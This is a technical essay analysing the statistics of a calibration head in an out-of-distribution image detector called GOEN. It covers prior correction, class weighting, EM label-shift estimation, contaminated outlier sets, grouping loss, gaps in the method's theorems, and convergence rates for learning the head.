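Lee and colleagues fit their detector's logistic regression on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers, which makes it a case-control study in this sense. If the regression's linear form is correct, adjusting it to a population with 99% ID images means adding $\log 99\approx 4.6$ to the intercept and leaving every layer's weight unchanged. If the true log odds aren't linear in the features, the best-fitting weights can also depend on the mix, because the fit favours regions where the training mixture has many examples.

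Changing the bias of the last layer adjusts a multilayer perceptron trained on hard labels to another prior. This does not work for GOEN, because its ideal output is $0.95-0.9\,\eta$, and no single constant added before the sigmoid turns that into the ideal output for another prior.

### Class weights

Developers can also change the prior without touching the data, by multiplying the loss of one class by a weight. With weight $w_1$ on ID examples and $w_0$ on outliers, the expected loss at one $m$ is

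$$-w_1\,\eta\log u-w_0\,(1-\eta)\log(1-u),$$

and setting its slope to zero gives

$$\frac{u}{1-u}=\frac{w_1}{w_0}\cdot\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The ratio of the weights on ID images and outliers multiplies the odds, as a change of prior does. Fitting a head to 5,000 ID images and 7,000 outliers with a weight of 1.4 on the ID images has the same ideal output as fitting it to equal numbers of each without weights. A developer who describes the output as a probability needs to report the weights along with the data.

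People often weight training examples by how serious each kind of error is. Elkan shows that multiplying the number or weight of the outliers by $c/(1-c)$ makes a classifier with a cutoff of 1/2 reach the decisions that belong to a cutoff $c$. For the hospital's cutoff of 0.95, the factor is 19. A scan with a posterior of 0.95 then gets an output of 0.5, so the software should read a scan automatically when the output is above 0.5. If the hospital also kept the cutoff of 0.95, it would account for the seriousness of errors twice and accept only scans with a posterior above 0.997. Elkan recommends training on the data as given and accounting for the seriousness of errors in the decision rule.

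### Estimating the deployment prior from unlabelled inputs

A hospital may not know what share of its scans is ID, but it has plenty of scans without labels. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave a procedure for this situation. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method that alternates between guessing hidden labels and re-estimating whatever depends on them. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) writes out the steps for any number of classes. For ID and OOD they are:

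1. Take the training prior as the initial estimate of $\pi'$.
2. Correct the head's output for every unlabelled input, using the current estimate of $\pi'$.
3. Average the corrected outputs, and make this average the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose that 90% of the inputs in deployment are ID, and that ID and OOD inputs each fall into the three bands in the same proportions as in training. Then 64% of the unlabelled inputs are near, 25.5% are in the middle band and 10.5% are far. The balanced outputs of 0.875, 0.455 and 0.077 average 0.684. Correcting the outputs to a prior of 0.684 raises the average to 0.780, and repeating the correction with each new average as the prior gives 0.830, 0.857 and 0.872. This estimate of the ID share requires no labels from deployment and settles at 0.90, where the mixture $\pi' p+(1-\pi')q$ reproduces the observed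 shares of the three bands exactly.

The procedure assumes that $p$ and $q$ are unchanged. Statisticians call this label shift, which *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) defines for any set of labels as the case where the distribution of the features given the label is the same in training and in use. This may be a fair approximation for two fixed categories, such as patients with and without a known disease. It is much harder to defend for outliers, since $q$ describes only the outliers that the developers collected. Suppose that the 10% of outliers in use resemble ID inputs more closely than the training outliers did, with 60% in the near band, 30% in the middle and 10% far. EM then estimates the ID share at 0.99. It attributes the near outliers to the ID class and misses nine tenths of all outliers, without any warning that the estimate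 is wrong.

EM also needs accurate posteriors to start from. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the original EM paper introduced this assumption and that later work rarely mentions it. GOEN's soft targets violate the assumption. With the original bands and 90% ID inputs, running EM on the ideal head's $1-s$ estimates the ID share at 94.4%, which implies 5.6% outliers instead of the true 10%.

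One can test a head by averaging its outputs over held-out examples from the training mixture, because the average of the true posterior is the prior. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* compares average predictions with true class proportions on CIFAR-10 and finds a systematic bias in temperature scaling, a popular one-parameter recalibration method. But GOEN's ideal head would pass this test on its balanced mixture, since $0.95-0.9\times0.5=0.5$. A test on a mixture with 90% ID images would expose the problem, because the average of $1-s$ would differ from the average of the true balanced posterior unless that posterior averaged 0.5.

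### Outlier sets that contain ID examples

So far, every example with the label "outlier" really was one. Suppose instead that a fraction $\kappa$ of the outlier set is ID, and that these examples are typical ID examples. The density of the outlier set is then $\kappa p+(1-\kappa)q$, and the ideal output under balanced sampling becomes

$$\tilde\eta=\frac{p}{p+\kappa p+(1-\kappa)q}\le\frac{1}{1+\kappa}.$$

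The output can't exceed this bound even where true outliers never occur ($q=0$). For $\kappa=0.1$, the bound is 0.91, and the output in the toy example falls from 0.875 to 0.814 in the near band and rises by less than 0.01 in the other two. If the developers know $\kappa$, they can recover the true odds by solving this formula for $p/q$.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) report counts in *In or Out?* that indicate how large $\kappa$ is in practice. They inspected 400 random images from each of twelve datasets that researchers use as outliers for ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of those classes, even in the background, and left out unclear images. The last column below gives the highest ideal output if a developer used that dataset as training outliers in a balanced mixture.

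| Outlier dataset | Share of ID images | Highest ideal output |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.63 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.64 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.71 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.83 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.95 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.98 |

Some contamination comes from overlapping categories. Places has a class "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". Other contamination comes from objects that happen to be in the picture, such as an aeroplane in an image labelled "sky". Removing overlapping categories doesn't remove these incidental cases, and *In or Out?* concludes that nobody can build a clean and challenging outlier set without checking the images by hand.

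These contaminating images are not typical ID images, so the bound in the table is only a guide. For example, Places contains many seashores, and "seashore" is an ImageNet-1K class. If 10% of an outlier set is ID and seashores are five times as common among those images as in the ID data, the highest ideal output for a seashore is $1/(1+0.1\times5)=0.67$. This limit doesn't apply to ID classes that never appear in the outlier set. Uneven contamination also changes the ideal ranking, which contamination with typical ID examples does not.

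ID examples in an outlier set can harm real training even when they don't harm the ideal ranking. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, report that such examples generally harm both the training and the final detection performance of classifiers that learn from outliers. They add that clean outlier sets become harder and more expensive to build as they grow. GOEN probably avoids this problem because house numbers and random noise are unlikely to show objects from CIFAR-10's ten classes.

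A later audit, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), found mistakes in both directions. It started from an earlier project that had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images and marked 474 as showing no ImageNet-1K class. Two new annotators examined each of the 474 independently, with help from image searches and a language model's description, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They found a valid ImageNet-1K object in 197 images (41.6%) and confirmed only 205 as OOD. Images that people label as outliers can therefore include many ID images, at least among images hard enough to need relabelling.

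Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed 655 images as OOD, including images that the earlier annotators had called uncertain. That is 1.3% of a validation set that researchers normally treat as purely ID. The true share may be higher, because the team left another 980 images unresolved.

Outliers in the ID set keep the output above a minimum value. If a fraction $\delta$ of the ID set consists of typical outliers, an input that is certainly an outlier still has odds of $\delta$ to 1 of coming from the ID set in a balanced mixture. For $\delta=0.013$, the output is 0.013, and correcting it for a mixture with 99% ID inputs raises it to 0.56. More than half of the images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found are close relatives of an ImageNet-1K class, so the minimum would apply to inputs like those and hardly at all to random noise.

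## What is lost when the head sees only a few summary scores?

Even with clean labels and the right prior, an ideal head can be wrong about every input. It gives the same probability to all images with the same $m$, although someone who saw the whole image could tell some of them apart.

Write $x$ for the whole input and $\eta(x)=P(t=1\mid x)$ for the posterior given all of it. Because $x$ determines $m$, the law of total expectation gives

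$$\eta(m)=\mathbb{E}[t\mid m]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[t\mid x]\mid m\big]=\mathbb{E}[\eta(x)\mid m].$$

So the posterior given the features is the average of $\eta(x)$ over the inputs that share those features, weighted by how common each input is in the mixture.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example that applies directly here. Suppose that among the inputs with some value of $m$, half have $\eta(x)=0.9$ and half have $\eta(x)=0.1$. Then $\eta(m)=0.5$. This is the right probability given $m$, since half of these inputs are ID, but it differs from $\eta(x)$ by 0.4 for every one of them.

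Whether this matters depends on the decision. At the hospital's cutoff of 0.95, all of these scans go to a doctor anyway. If a doctor's reading cost 20 units instead of 5, the cutoff would fall to 0.8. With a head that outputs 0.5, every scan would still go to the doctor, at 20 units each. Software with access to $\eta(x)$ would read the 0.9 half automatically at an expected cost of 10 units, lowering the average to 15, a reduction that better training of the head can't achieve.

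### How much is lost

The expected loss of any head $u(m)$ splits into three parts. For BCE, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's decomposition becomes

$$R(u)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\eta(m)\,\|\,u(m))]}_{\text{fitting error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\eta(x)\,\|\,\eta(m))]}_{\text{lost between } x \text{ and } m}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(\eta(x))]}_{\text{left even with all of } x}.$$

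The fitting error is the head's excess risk over the best function of $m$. The middle term equals the conditional mutual information $I(t;x\mid m)$, which measures how much the rest of the input reveals about the label once $m$ is known. Under the Brier score, it is instead $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\eta(x)\mid m)]$, the expected variance of $\eta(x)$ among inputs with the same $m$.

In the example, this variance is $0.4^2=0.16$. An ideal head on $m$ has a BCE of 0.693, the same as always predicting 0.5, while an ideal predictor with the whole input would have a BCE of 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is the conditional mutual information.

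Adjusting the head's output after training doesn't help, because any function of the output is still a function of $m$. As Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out, recalibration can reduce only the mismatch between the outputs and the observed frequencies. Reducing the middle term requires different features.

### Estimating the loss on a trained network

This kind of loss is usually called grouping loss, because it comes from grouping inputs with different posteriors under one score. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) credit the decomposition to Kull and Flach (2015) and define grouping loss for the model's final output. A head therefore adds grouping loss if it gives the same output to two values of $m$ with different posteriors. For an ideal head, the grouping loss equals the middle term above.

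We can't compute the grouping loss directly because $\eta(x)$ is unknown, but we can often show that it isn't zero. For example, suppose we divide the inputs with a score near 0.7 into two equal-sized regions of the feature space, and 60% of the examples in one region are positive and 80% in the other. The single score of 0.7 doesn't reflect this difference. The variance between the two regions' positive rates is 0.01, which is a lower bound on the grouping loss at this score because $\eta(x)$ may also vary within each region.

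Perez-Lebel and colleagues turn this idea into an estimator. They sort the examples into bins by score and let a decision tree divide each bin, using the outputs of the network's penultimate layer. The tree chooses its regions on one part of the data, and they measure the share of positives on the other part. They then make two corrections:

- Small regions differ by chance. With 30 examples in each of two regions and a true rate of 0.7 in both, the naive estimate would average 0.0035 instead of 0.
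- A wide bin contains inputs with different scores, so some of the variation inside it isn't grouping loss.

They applied the method to fifteen image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration didn't affect it. On ordinary ImageNet-1K images they found little or none. They also tested a language model that they had fine-tuned on five topics. They found grouping loss on five new topics and no evidence of it on the original five.

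The scores in these experiments are classifiers' confidences in an answer, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to calibration heads. But people use calibration heads because they expect unfamiliar inputs, so the pattern is still a reason for concern. The same method would work for GOEN if one took held-out images with similar outputs, divided them into groups using the 512 numbers in $z$, and compared the share of ID images in each group. Ray reports no such test.

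### When a few scores lose nothing

Nothing is lost exactly when all inputs with the same $m$ have the same $\eta(x)$, ignoring inputs that never occur. The odds of being ID are the density ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ times a constant, so this ratio for whole inputs must be a function of $m$. Statisticians then call $m$ sufficient for the label.

Three scores can therefore be enough in principle, since a head whose only input was the density ratio, a single number, would lose nothing. But the ratio depends on the outliers, so scores that are sufficient for one set of outliers can be poor for another.

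*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers follow the same distribution with mean 2. The log density ratio is $2-2x$, so inputs with lower $x$ are more ID-like, even when they are far from the ID mean. Suppose that a head receives only the distance $|x|$ from the ID mean, and that the mixture is balanced.

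| Input | Distance | $\eta(x)$ | $\eta(m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=2$ | 2 | 0.119 | 0.213 |
| $x=-2$ | 2 | 0.998 | 0.213 |

The average is close to the lower value because inputs near 2 are about eight times as common in the mixture as inputs near −2. An ideal head has an AUROC of 0.921 if it sees $x$ and 0.855 if it sees only $|x|$. If the outliers were instead centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, the head would lose no relevant information by seeing only the distance.

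### Does GOEN's theory show that its scores are sufficient?

Theorem 1 in Ray's appendix is about the sufficiency of the 640 numbers that GOEN takes from two layers of the network. It assumes that, among images with the same 640 numbers, ID images and outliers have the same distribution, and concludes that the density ratio depends only on those numbers. The conclusion follows, but the assumption is just sufficiency stated another way, and Ray gives no evidence for it. The theorem also doesn't cover GOEN's next two steps, which compress the 640 numbers to 512 and then to three scores.

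Theorem 3 switches from $\eta(\tilde z)$, the posterior given the rescaled vector, to $\eta(m)$ without justifying this last step. Averaging $\eta(\tilde z)$ can't give $\eta(m)$, because the entropy $m_3$ comes from the classifier's outputs, which depend on the length of $z$, and rescaling removes that length. If we condition on the original $z$ instead, $\eta(m)$ is the average of $\eta(z)$, but the proof gives no reason to think that $\eta(m)$ equals $\eta(z)$ or $\eta(x)$.

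Theorem 2 comes closest to filling the gap. Ray assumes that the vectors $\tilde z$ of each class are normally distributed around the class mean, that all classes have the same covariance, and that the outliers have constant density. He concludes that the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance, $M=\min_c d_c$, is a monotone transformation of the log density of the ID images. If this were true, the density ratio would be a function of $m_1$ alone, and the head would need nothing else from $\tilde z$.

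The proof doesn't establish this. For $C$ equally common classes, it shows that for some constant $k$

$$-\tfrac12 M\;\le\;\log p(\tilde z)+k\;\le\;-\tfrac12 M+\log C.$$

The log density therefore lies in a band of width $\log C$ around a decreasing function of $M$. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, the inequality allows two points with the same $M$ to differ in density by up to a factor of 10.

One counterexample is a mixture that *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) uses as an illustration. It has two equally common classes in one dimension, with means −2 and 2, each with variance 1.

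| Point | $M$ | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.027 |
| 3.9 | 3.61 | 0.033 |

The points 0 and 4 are equally far from their nearest class mean, but the density at 0 is twice the density at 4, because both classes contribute equally at 0 while the class at −2 contributes almost nothing at 4. A factor of 2 is the most that the band allows for two classes. The point 3.9 is nearer to a class mean than 0 is but has a lower density, so $M$ doesn't rank the points correctly by density. If the outliers are uniform between −5 and 5 and the mixture is balanced, $\eta$ is 0.35 at 0 and 0.21 at 4.

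Morteza and Li also observe that the Mahalanobis score isn't aligned with the density. Their replacement, GEM, is $\log\sum_c e^{-d_c/2}$, which equals the log density up to a constant under the same assumptions. In practice, the two scores detect outliers almost equally well. Averaged over six outlier datasets, the AUROC is 93.24% for Mahalanobis and 93.23% for GEM with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and 82.70% and 82.67% with CIFAR-100. Using GEM in $m_1$ would fix this step of Ray's argument but would probably change GOEN's results very little.

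The assumption about the outliers is a bigger problem. Ray's main example of an outlier distribution is uniform over the unit sphere, but GOEN sets all negative values to zero in the last step of computing $z$, so no image can reach the parts of the sphere with negative coordinates. He also allows any outlier density that is constant in the region of interest, but doesn't show that house numbers and noise have such a density. If they don't, the density ratio depends on where their features lie, which can't be determined from the distance to the nearest CIFAR-10 class.

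### Features that do not separate ID from OOD

The head can't recover a difference that the network has already removed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows this in a small example with a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified these three with 95% accuracy, but the features of dogs, which were not in the training data, overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the ID images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The training task had not required the network to represent what distinguishes dogs from cats.

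The paper tests larger networks by training a linear classifier on their features, using images labelled as ID or outlier. Ordinary detectors don't have these labels, but even with them the classifier couldn't separate the groups cleanly on difficult outlier sets. For ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1K. The paper calls this shortfall irreducible, which goes too far because a nonlinear classifier might find differences in the same features that a linear one misses. GOEN's head is nonlinear, but it works with three scores instead of the full features.

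Entropy doesn't reliably make up for the missing information. Many ordinary ImageNet images show several objects, and the networks were often uncertain about which one to name. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated these ID images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. For images of striped textures, which are outliers, the uncertainty looked the same as for ID images. Adding a distance score to a confidence score helped only some networks on some datasets. A trained head can combine such scores better than a simple sum can, but no combination can separate inputs with identical scores.

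*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. Suppose all training images come from one domain, such as one kind of scanner. The domain's properties are the same for every class, so they don't help tell the classes apart. The paper's theorem states that a network that keeps only what it needs for the class labels retains no information about these properties. An image from another scanner could then have the same features as one from the training domain.

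*Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that real networks may not compress this thoroughly. For partial compression, it uses Fano's inequality to turn a limit on information into a minimum error rate. For example, if the features contain 0.1 bits of information about whether an input is ID, any detector that uses them must misclassify at least 32% of a balanced mixture of ID and OOD inputs.

GOEN's AUROC on house numbers is 0.937, which is far from complete collapse. Ray's ablation weakly supports his use of an early layer. In a variant of GOEN, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.916 with the early and last layers and 0.899 with only the last. Each of these two figures comes from a single run. The two-layer version had a standard deviation of 0.013 over five runs, so the difference of 0.017 could be partly chance.

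### Why three inputs may still be better than hundreds

A head with more inputs has more information but must learn a harder function. Dividing each of GOEN's three scores into ten bands gives 1,000 combinations. The 12,000 images available for fitting the head would put 12 in each combination on average, enough for a rough estimate of the ID share. With 512 features and only two bands each, there are about $10^{154}$ combinations, so almost every image would be the only one in its combination.

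A neural network can generalise from similar inputs, so it doesn't need examples of every combination. But giving GOEN's head 512 inputs, with the same hidden layers, would increase its parameters from 2,369 to 34,945, with the same 12,000 images to fit them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues similarly note that, for classifiers, estimating the probability of a label given a whole vector of scores takes many samples, whereas estimating it given a single score is a one-dimensional problem.

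Distance-based methods also work less well when there are too many dimensions. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* that a modern network can have more than a million internal values, so they compress each layer before comparing inputs.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing these directions required the outliers themselves, and the best choice for one outlier set made detection worse on others. A head that received all 512 features could likewise learn directions that identify house numbers but are useless for detecting other outliers, which is less likely when it receives only three general scores.

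Developers can check the trade-off on their own mixture by fitting a second head to the three scores plus the 512 numbers and comparing the two heads' BCE on held-out data. The difference reflects only lost information and fitting error. If the larger head is clearly better and the smaller one fits its three inputs well, the scores omit useful information. A tie is harder to interpret, because greater fitting error in the larger head may have offset the benefit of its extra information.

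## When does the fitted head converge as the data grow?

Theorem 3 lets the head be any measurable function of the three features, and for that class the convergence claim is false. ERM minimizes the average loss on the sample. If no two training examples have the same features, a function can achieve zero loss by outputting 1 at every ID example and 0 at every outlier. It can output anything everywhere else, because the sample contains no examples there.

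Features such as a log distance vary continuously, so a new input almost never has exactly the same features as a training example. The expected loss therefore depends only on the head's outputs away from the training examples, which ERM doesn't determine. If those outputs all equal 0.5, the expected loss is 0.693 however large the sample is. If they all equal 0, the loss on every new ID example is infinite. If they equal $\eta(m)$, the head is ideal. All three functions minimise the average loss on the sample, so there is no single minimiser to converge. Soft targets don't change this, because the minimisers then output 0.05 or 0.95 at the training examples and can still output anything elsewhere.

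The claim is true for features with only a few possible values. With the three distance bands, ERM returns the share of ID examples in each band. In a sample of 12,000 from the balanced mixture, about 4,800 examples fall in the near band, and the standard error of their ID share is 0.005. This error shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

The function class has to contain a good approximation to $\eta$, but it must also be small enough that a low loss on the sample implies a low expected loss. Ray's proof uses a "sufficiently rich function class", which isn't enough to make the claim true, since the richest class, that of all measurable functions, is too large.

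### Many heads at once

If developers fix a head before they see the data, the law of large numbers implies that its average loss on the sample approaches its expected loss as the sample grows. But ERM uses the data to choose the head, and it favours heads whose average loss happens to be lower than their expected loss. A convergence proof therefore has to show that the two losses are close for every head in the class at the same time.

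For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality does this. Suppose that there are $K$ heads and that every loss lies in an interval of length $M$. With probability at least 95%, every head's average loss on $n$ examples is then within

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\log(40K)}{2n}}$$

of its expected loss. Take a million heads whose outputs all lie between 0.05 and 0.95, so that their losses lie between 0.05 and 3.00. With 12,000 examples, the bound is 0.08. Increasing the number of heads to a trillion raises it only to 0.11. Allowing outputs from 0.0001 to 0.9999, with a million heads, raises it to 0.25.

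A neural network's weights can be set in infinitely many ways, but many settings give almost the same function. Theorists therefore count the fewest heads needed so that every head in the class is close to at least one of them. *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification* (Kim, Ohn and Kim, 2019) quotes a bound on the logarithm of this number for ReLU networks, whose hidden units replace negative values with zero, as GOEN's do. The bound is about 94,000 for a network the size of GOEN's head if features are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, weights are at most 1, and "close" means that the logits match to within 0.01.

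If we put 94,000 in place of $\log(40K)$ and keep $M$ at 2.94, the guarantee at 12,000 examples is that the two losses differ by at most 5.8, which is useless. GOEN's head may still not have overfitted, because the count includes every network of this size, and training would never reach most of them. But having fewer parameters than examples (2,369 against 12,000) doesn't by itself guarantee that the two losses are close. For a network of fixed size, the bound goes to zero as the number of examples grows, and at 12 million examples it is 0.18.

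### Three sources of error

Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of heads, $\hat R$ the average loss on the sample, and $\hat u$ the head that training actually produces. Its excess risk satisfies

$$R(\hat u)-R(\eta)\;\le\;\underbrace{\inf_{u\in\mathcal F}R(u)-R(\eta)}_{\text{approximation}}\;+\;\underbrace{2\sup_{u\in\mathcal F}|R(u)-\hat R(u)|}_{\text{estimation}}\;+\;\underbrace{\hat R(\hat u)-\inf_{u\in\mathcal F}\hat R(u)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

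The approximation error is the excess risk of the best head in the class, and more data can't reduce it. The estimation error comes from comparing heads on a finite sample. The optimisation error is how far training ends above the lowest achievable average loss on that sample. If all three errors go to zero, the excess risk does too, and so does the mean squared error of the probabilities, by Pinsker's inequality.

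Enlarging the class reduces the approximation error and increases the estimation error. A simple head shows the trade-off exactly. Suppose that a single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that $\eta(m)=m$. The developers cut the range into $k$ equal bins, each with the same number of examples spread evenly across it, and output the share of ID examples in the bin. This is ERM over the functions that are constant within each bin. The mean squared error of its output is

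$$\frac{1}{12k^2}+\frac{k}{6n}.$$

The first term is the variation of $\eta$ within a bin, and the second is the sampling noise in the shares.

| Number of bins | Root-mean-square error at $n=12{,}000$ | at $n=1.2$ million |
|---|---|---|
| always 2 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| $n^{1/3}$ (23, then 106) | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| $n/12$ (1,000, then 100,000) | 0.118 | 0.118 |

The head converges when the number of bins grows, but more slowly than the sample. With two bins, the approximation error remains however large the sample is. With $n/12$ bins, the approximation error vanishes as the sample grows, but the sampling noise remains because every bin always has 12 examples.

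The narrow bins can also make the BCE infinite, a problem that the squared error does not show. In a bin where $\eta$ is about 0.05, the probability that all 12 examples are outliers is 0.54. If they are, the head outputs exactly 0, and the next ID example in that bin has an infinite BCE. A proof of convergence for BCE must therefore also limit how fast the outputs can approach 0 and 1.

Kim and colleagues provide one explicit set of the regularity conditions that Ray leaves unstated, for ERM over a class that changes with $n$:

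- The loss has a bounded slope. BCE satisfies this as a function of the logit, where its slope is $u-t$ and so never exceeds 1 in size. As a function of the probability, its slope is unbounded.
- The best head in the class has an excess risk that shrinks at some power of $n$.
- The logits stay below a limit, which may depend on $n$.
- Heads with a small excess risk have losses that are close to the ideal head's on most examples, and not just on average.
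- The logarithm of the number of distinguishable heads is small compared with $n$.

For independent examples, they show that the excess risk of an exact minimiser is then very likely to shrink at the slower of two rates, one set by the approximation error and the other by the size of the class. Ray's second claim needs a theorem of this kind, but someone still has to verify the conditions for a particular head.

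### Which examples count

All of this assumes that the pairs $(m_i,t_i)$ are independent draws from the mixture whose posterior the developers want. GOEN's sample differs from this in a few ways, most of them harmless. Fixing the number of ID images in advance doesn't matter, since the averages within each group still converge. The batches contain as many noise images as house numbers, so each of the 2,000 noise images appears 2.5 times as often as each of the 5,000 house numbers. The resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 10,700 equally weighted examples, instead of 12,000, according to a standard formula for unequal weights. Showing the same images again in later epochs helps the optimiser but adds no information about $\eta$.

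The choice of ID images matters more. Images used to fit the class means and the covariance matrix lie closer to the means than new images do. If we ignore the small constant that Ray adds to the covariance matrix, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the fitting images from their own class mean is exactly 512, the number of dimensions. If the vectors were normally distributed within each class, the average for new images would be about 518 with 45,000 fitting images, and about 1,080 with 1,000. A head trained on the fitting images would converge to the wrong posterior, because their distances are smaller than those of the ID inputs it receives in use.

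With 45,000 images this effect is small, but the network was also trained to classify those same images, which can make them look even more typical. Ray avoids most of the problem by training the head on the validation images. These were used to choose when to stop training the network, but that choice uses far less information about them than fitting millions of weights would.

The network must also stay frozen. If developers retrained it as they collected more data, the features would change, and so would $\eta(m)$, the function the head is supposed to converge to.

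### What universal approximation settles

Ray's example of a sufficiently rich class is "a universal approximator like an MLP". In 1989, several mathematicians proved universal approximation for networks with one hidden layer. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some such network stays within the tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. The posterior may not be continuous, but by Lusin's theorem any measurable function agrees with a continuous one except on an arbitrarily small share of the inputs. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) combines the two results to show that a wide enough network can bring the approximation error below any positive number.

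The features lie in a bounded region, as these results require. The entropy is at most 2.30 and the cosine feature at most 1. Ray adds $10^{-5}$ to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, and the rescaled vectors have length one. The squared distance therefore can't exceed 400,000, and $m_1$ can't exceed 12.9.

But the universal approximation theorem applies to networks that can be as large as needed. GOEN's head has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and their sizes stay fixed as the data grow. With one input and one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, for instance, the logit has at most 65 linear pieces, so it can't fit a function with 200 separate peaks no matter how many examples there are. The posterior given three summary scores is probably much simpler than that, and GOEN's head may approximate it very well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

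The theorem also leaves open whether the network with the lowest loss on a sample is a good one, since it guarantees only that a good network exists. For example, the binned head with $n/12$ bins can also approximate any continuous posterior, but it never converges.

### How many examples?

Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2024), in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, prove a rate of convergence for ReLU networks trained with BCE. They assume that $\eta$ is Hölder-$\beta$, a measure of smoothness. For $\beta=1$, this means that the difference in $\eta$ between two inputs is at most a constant times the distance between them. Larger values of $\beta$ require derivatives that also change gradually. If $\hat u_n$ is the network with the lowest average loss on $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, then for some constant $C$

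$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat u_n)-R(\eta)\big]\;\le\; C\left(\frac{(\log n)^5}{n}\right)^{\beta/(\beta+d)}.$$

The result places no condition on how the inputs are distributed within the unit cube, but it does restrict the networks:

- The depth grows in proportion to $\log n$.
- The width grows in proportion to $(n/(\log n)^5)^{d/(d+\beta)}$.
- The number of non-zero weights and biases grows in proportion to the width times $\log n$. Ordinary layers of this width would have far more, so most weights must be zero.
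- No weight exceeds a fixed power of $n$.
- The size of the logit has a limit, which lies between $\frac{\beta}{d+\beta}\log n$ and a constant multiple of $\log n$.

GOEN's head doesn't follow this recipe, since its size is fixed and its layers are ordinary. If it did, with $d=3$, $\beta=1$, $n=12{,}000$ and all constants set to one, the prescribed width would be a quarter of a hidden unit and the bound on the excess risk would be 1.57. A head that always outputs 0.5 has a total risk of 0.693, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this sample size. The bound falls below 0.693 at about 3.3 million examples and reaches 0.01 at about $6\times10^{15}$.

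These figures show that a theorem about the limit can be true without guaranteeing anything about a head fitted to 12,000 images. They do not predict how well GOEN's head works, because they depend on constants that nobody has calculated.

The powers of $n$ are more informative than the logarithms, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on those powers in the worst case. A linear head can converge much faster if its assumptions are true. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the true log odds are linear in $d$ independent normal features of equal variance, logistic regression stopped at a suitable time has excess risk of at most order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

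| Assumption about $\eta$ | Order of excess risk | At $n=12{,}000$ | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds linear in 3 features | $3/n$ | 0.00025 | 2 times |
| $\beta=3$, 3 features | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.009 | 4 times |
| $\beta=1$, 3 features | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.096 | 16 times |
| $\beta=1$, 512 features | $n^{-1/513}$ | 0.98 | $2^{513}$ times |

By Pinsker's inequality, an excess risk of 0.096 allows a root-mean-square error of up to 0.22 in the probabilities. The last row is the strongest reason to give the head three scores instead of the whole vector $z$. A head with 512 inputs could still converge quickly if $\eta$ had a simpler structure. Zhang and colleagues prove that when $\eta$ is built up in stages from functions of only a few variables each, the rate depends on the number of variables each function takes instead of on $d$.

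### Infinite logits

Good convergence rates for BCE had been hard to prove because the ideal logit, $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, is infinite wherever $\eta$ is 0 or 1. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier results either gave very slow rates or required restrictive conditions.

GOEN's noise images come close to this case. With hard labels, no finite logit would minimise the loss on them, so training could keep increasing the weights indefinitely. An AUROC of 1.000 on a few thousand images can't distinguish a true posterior of 0 (a logit of $-\infty$) from one of 0.0001 (a logit of −9.2).

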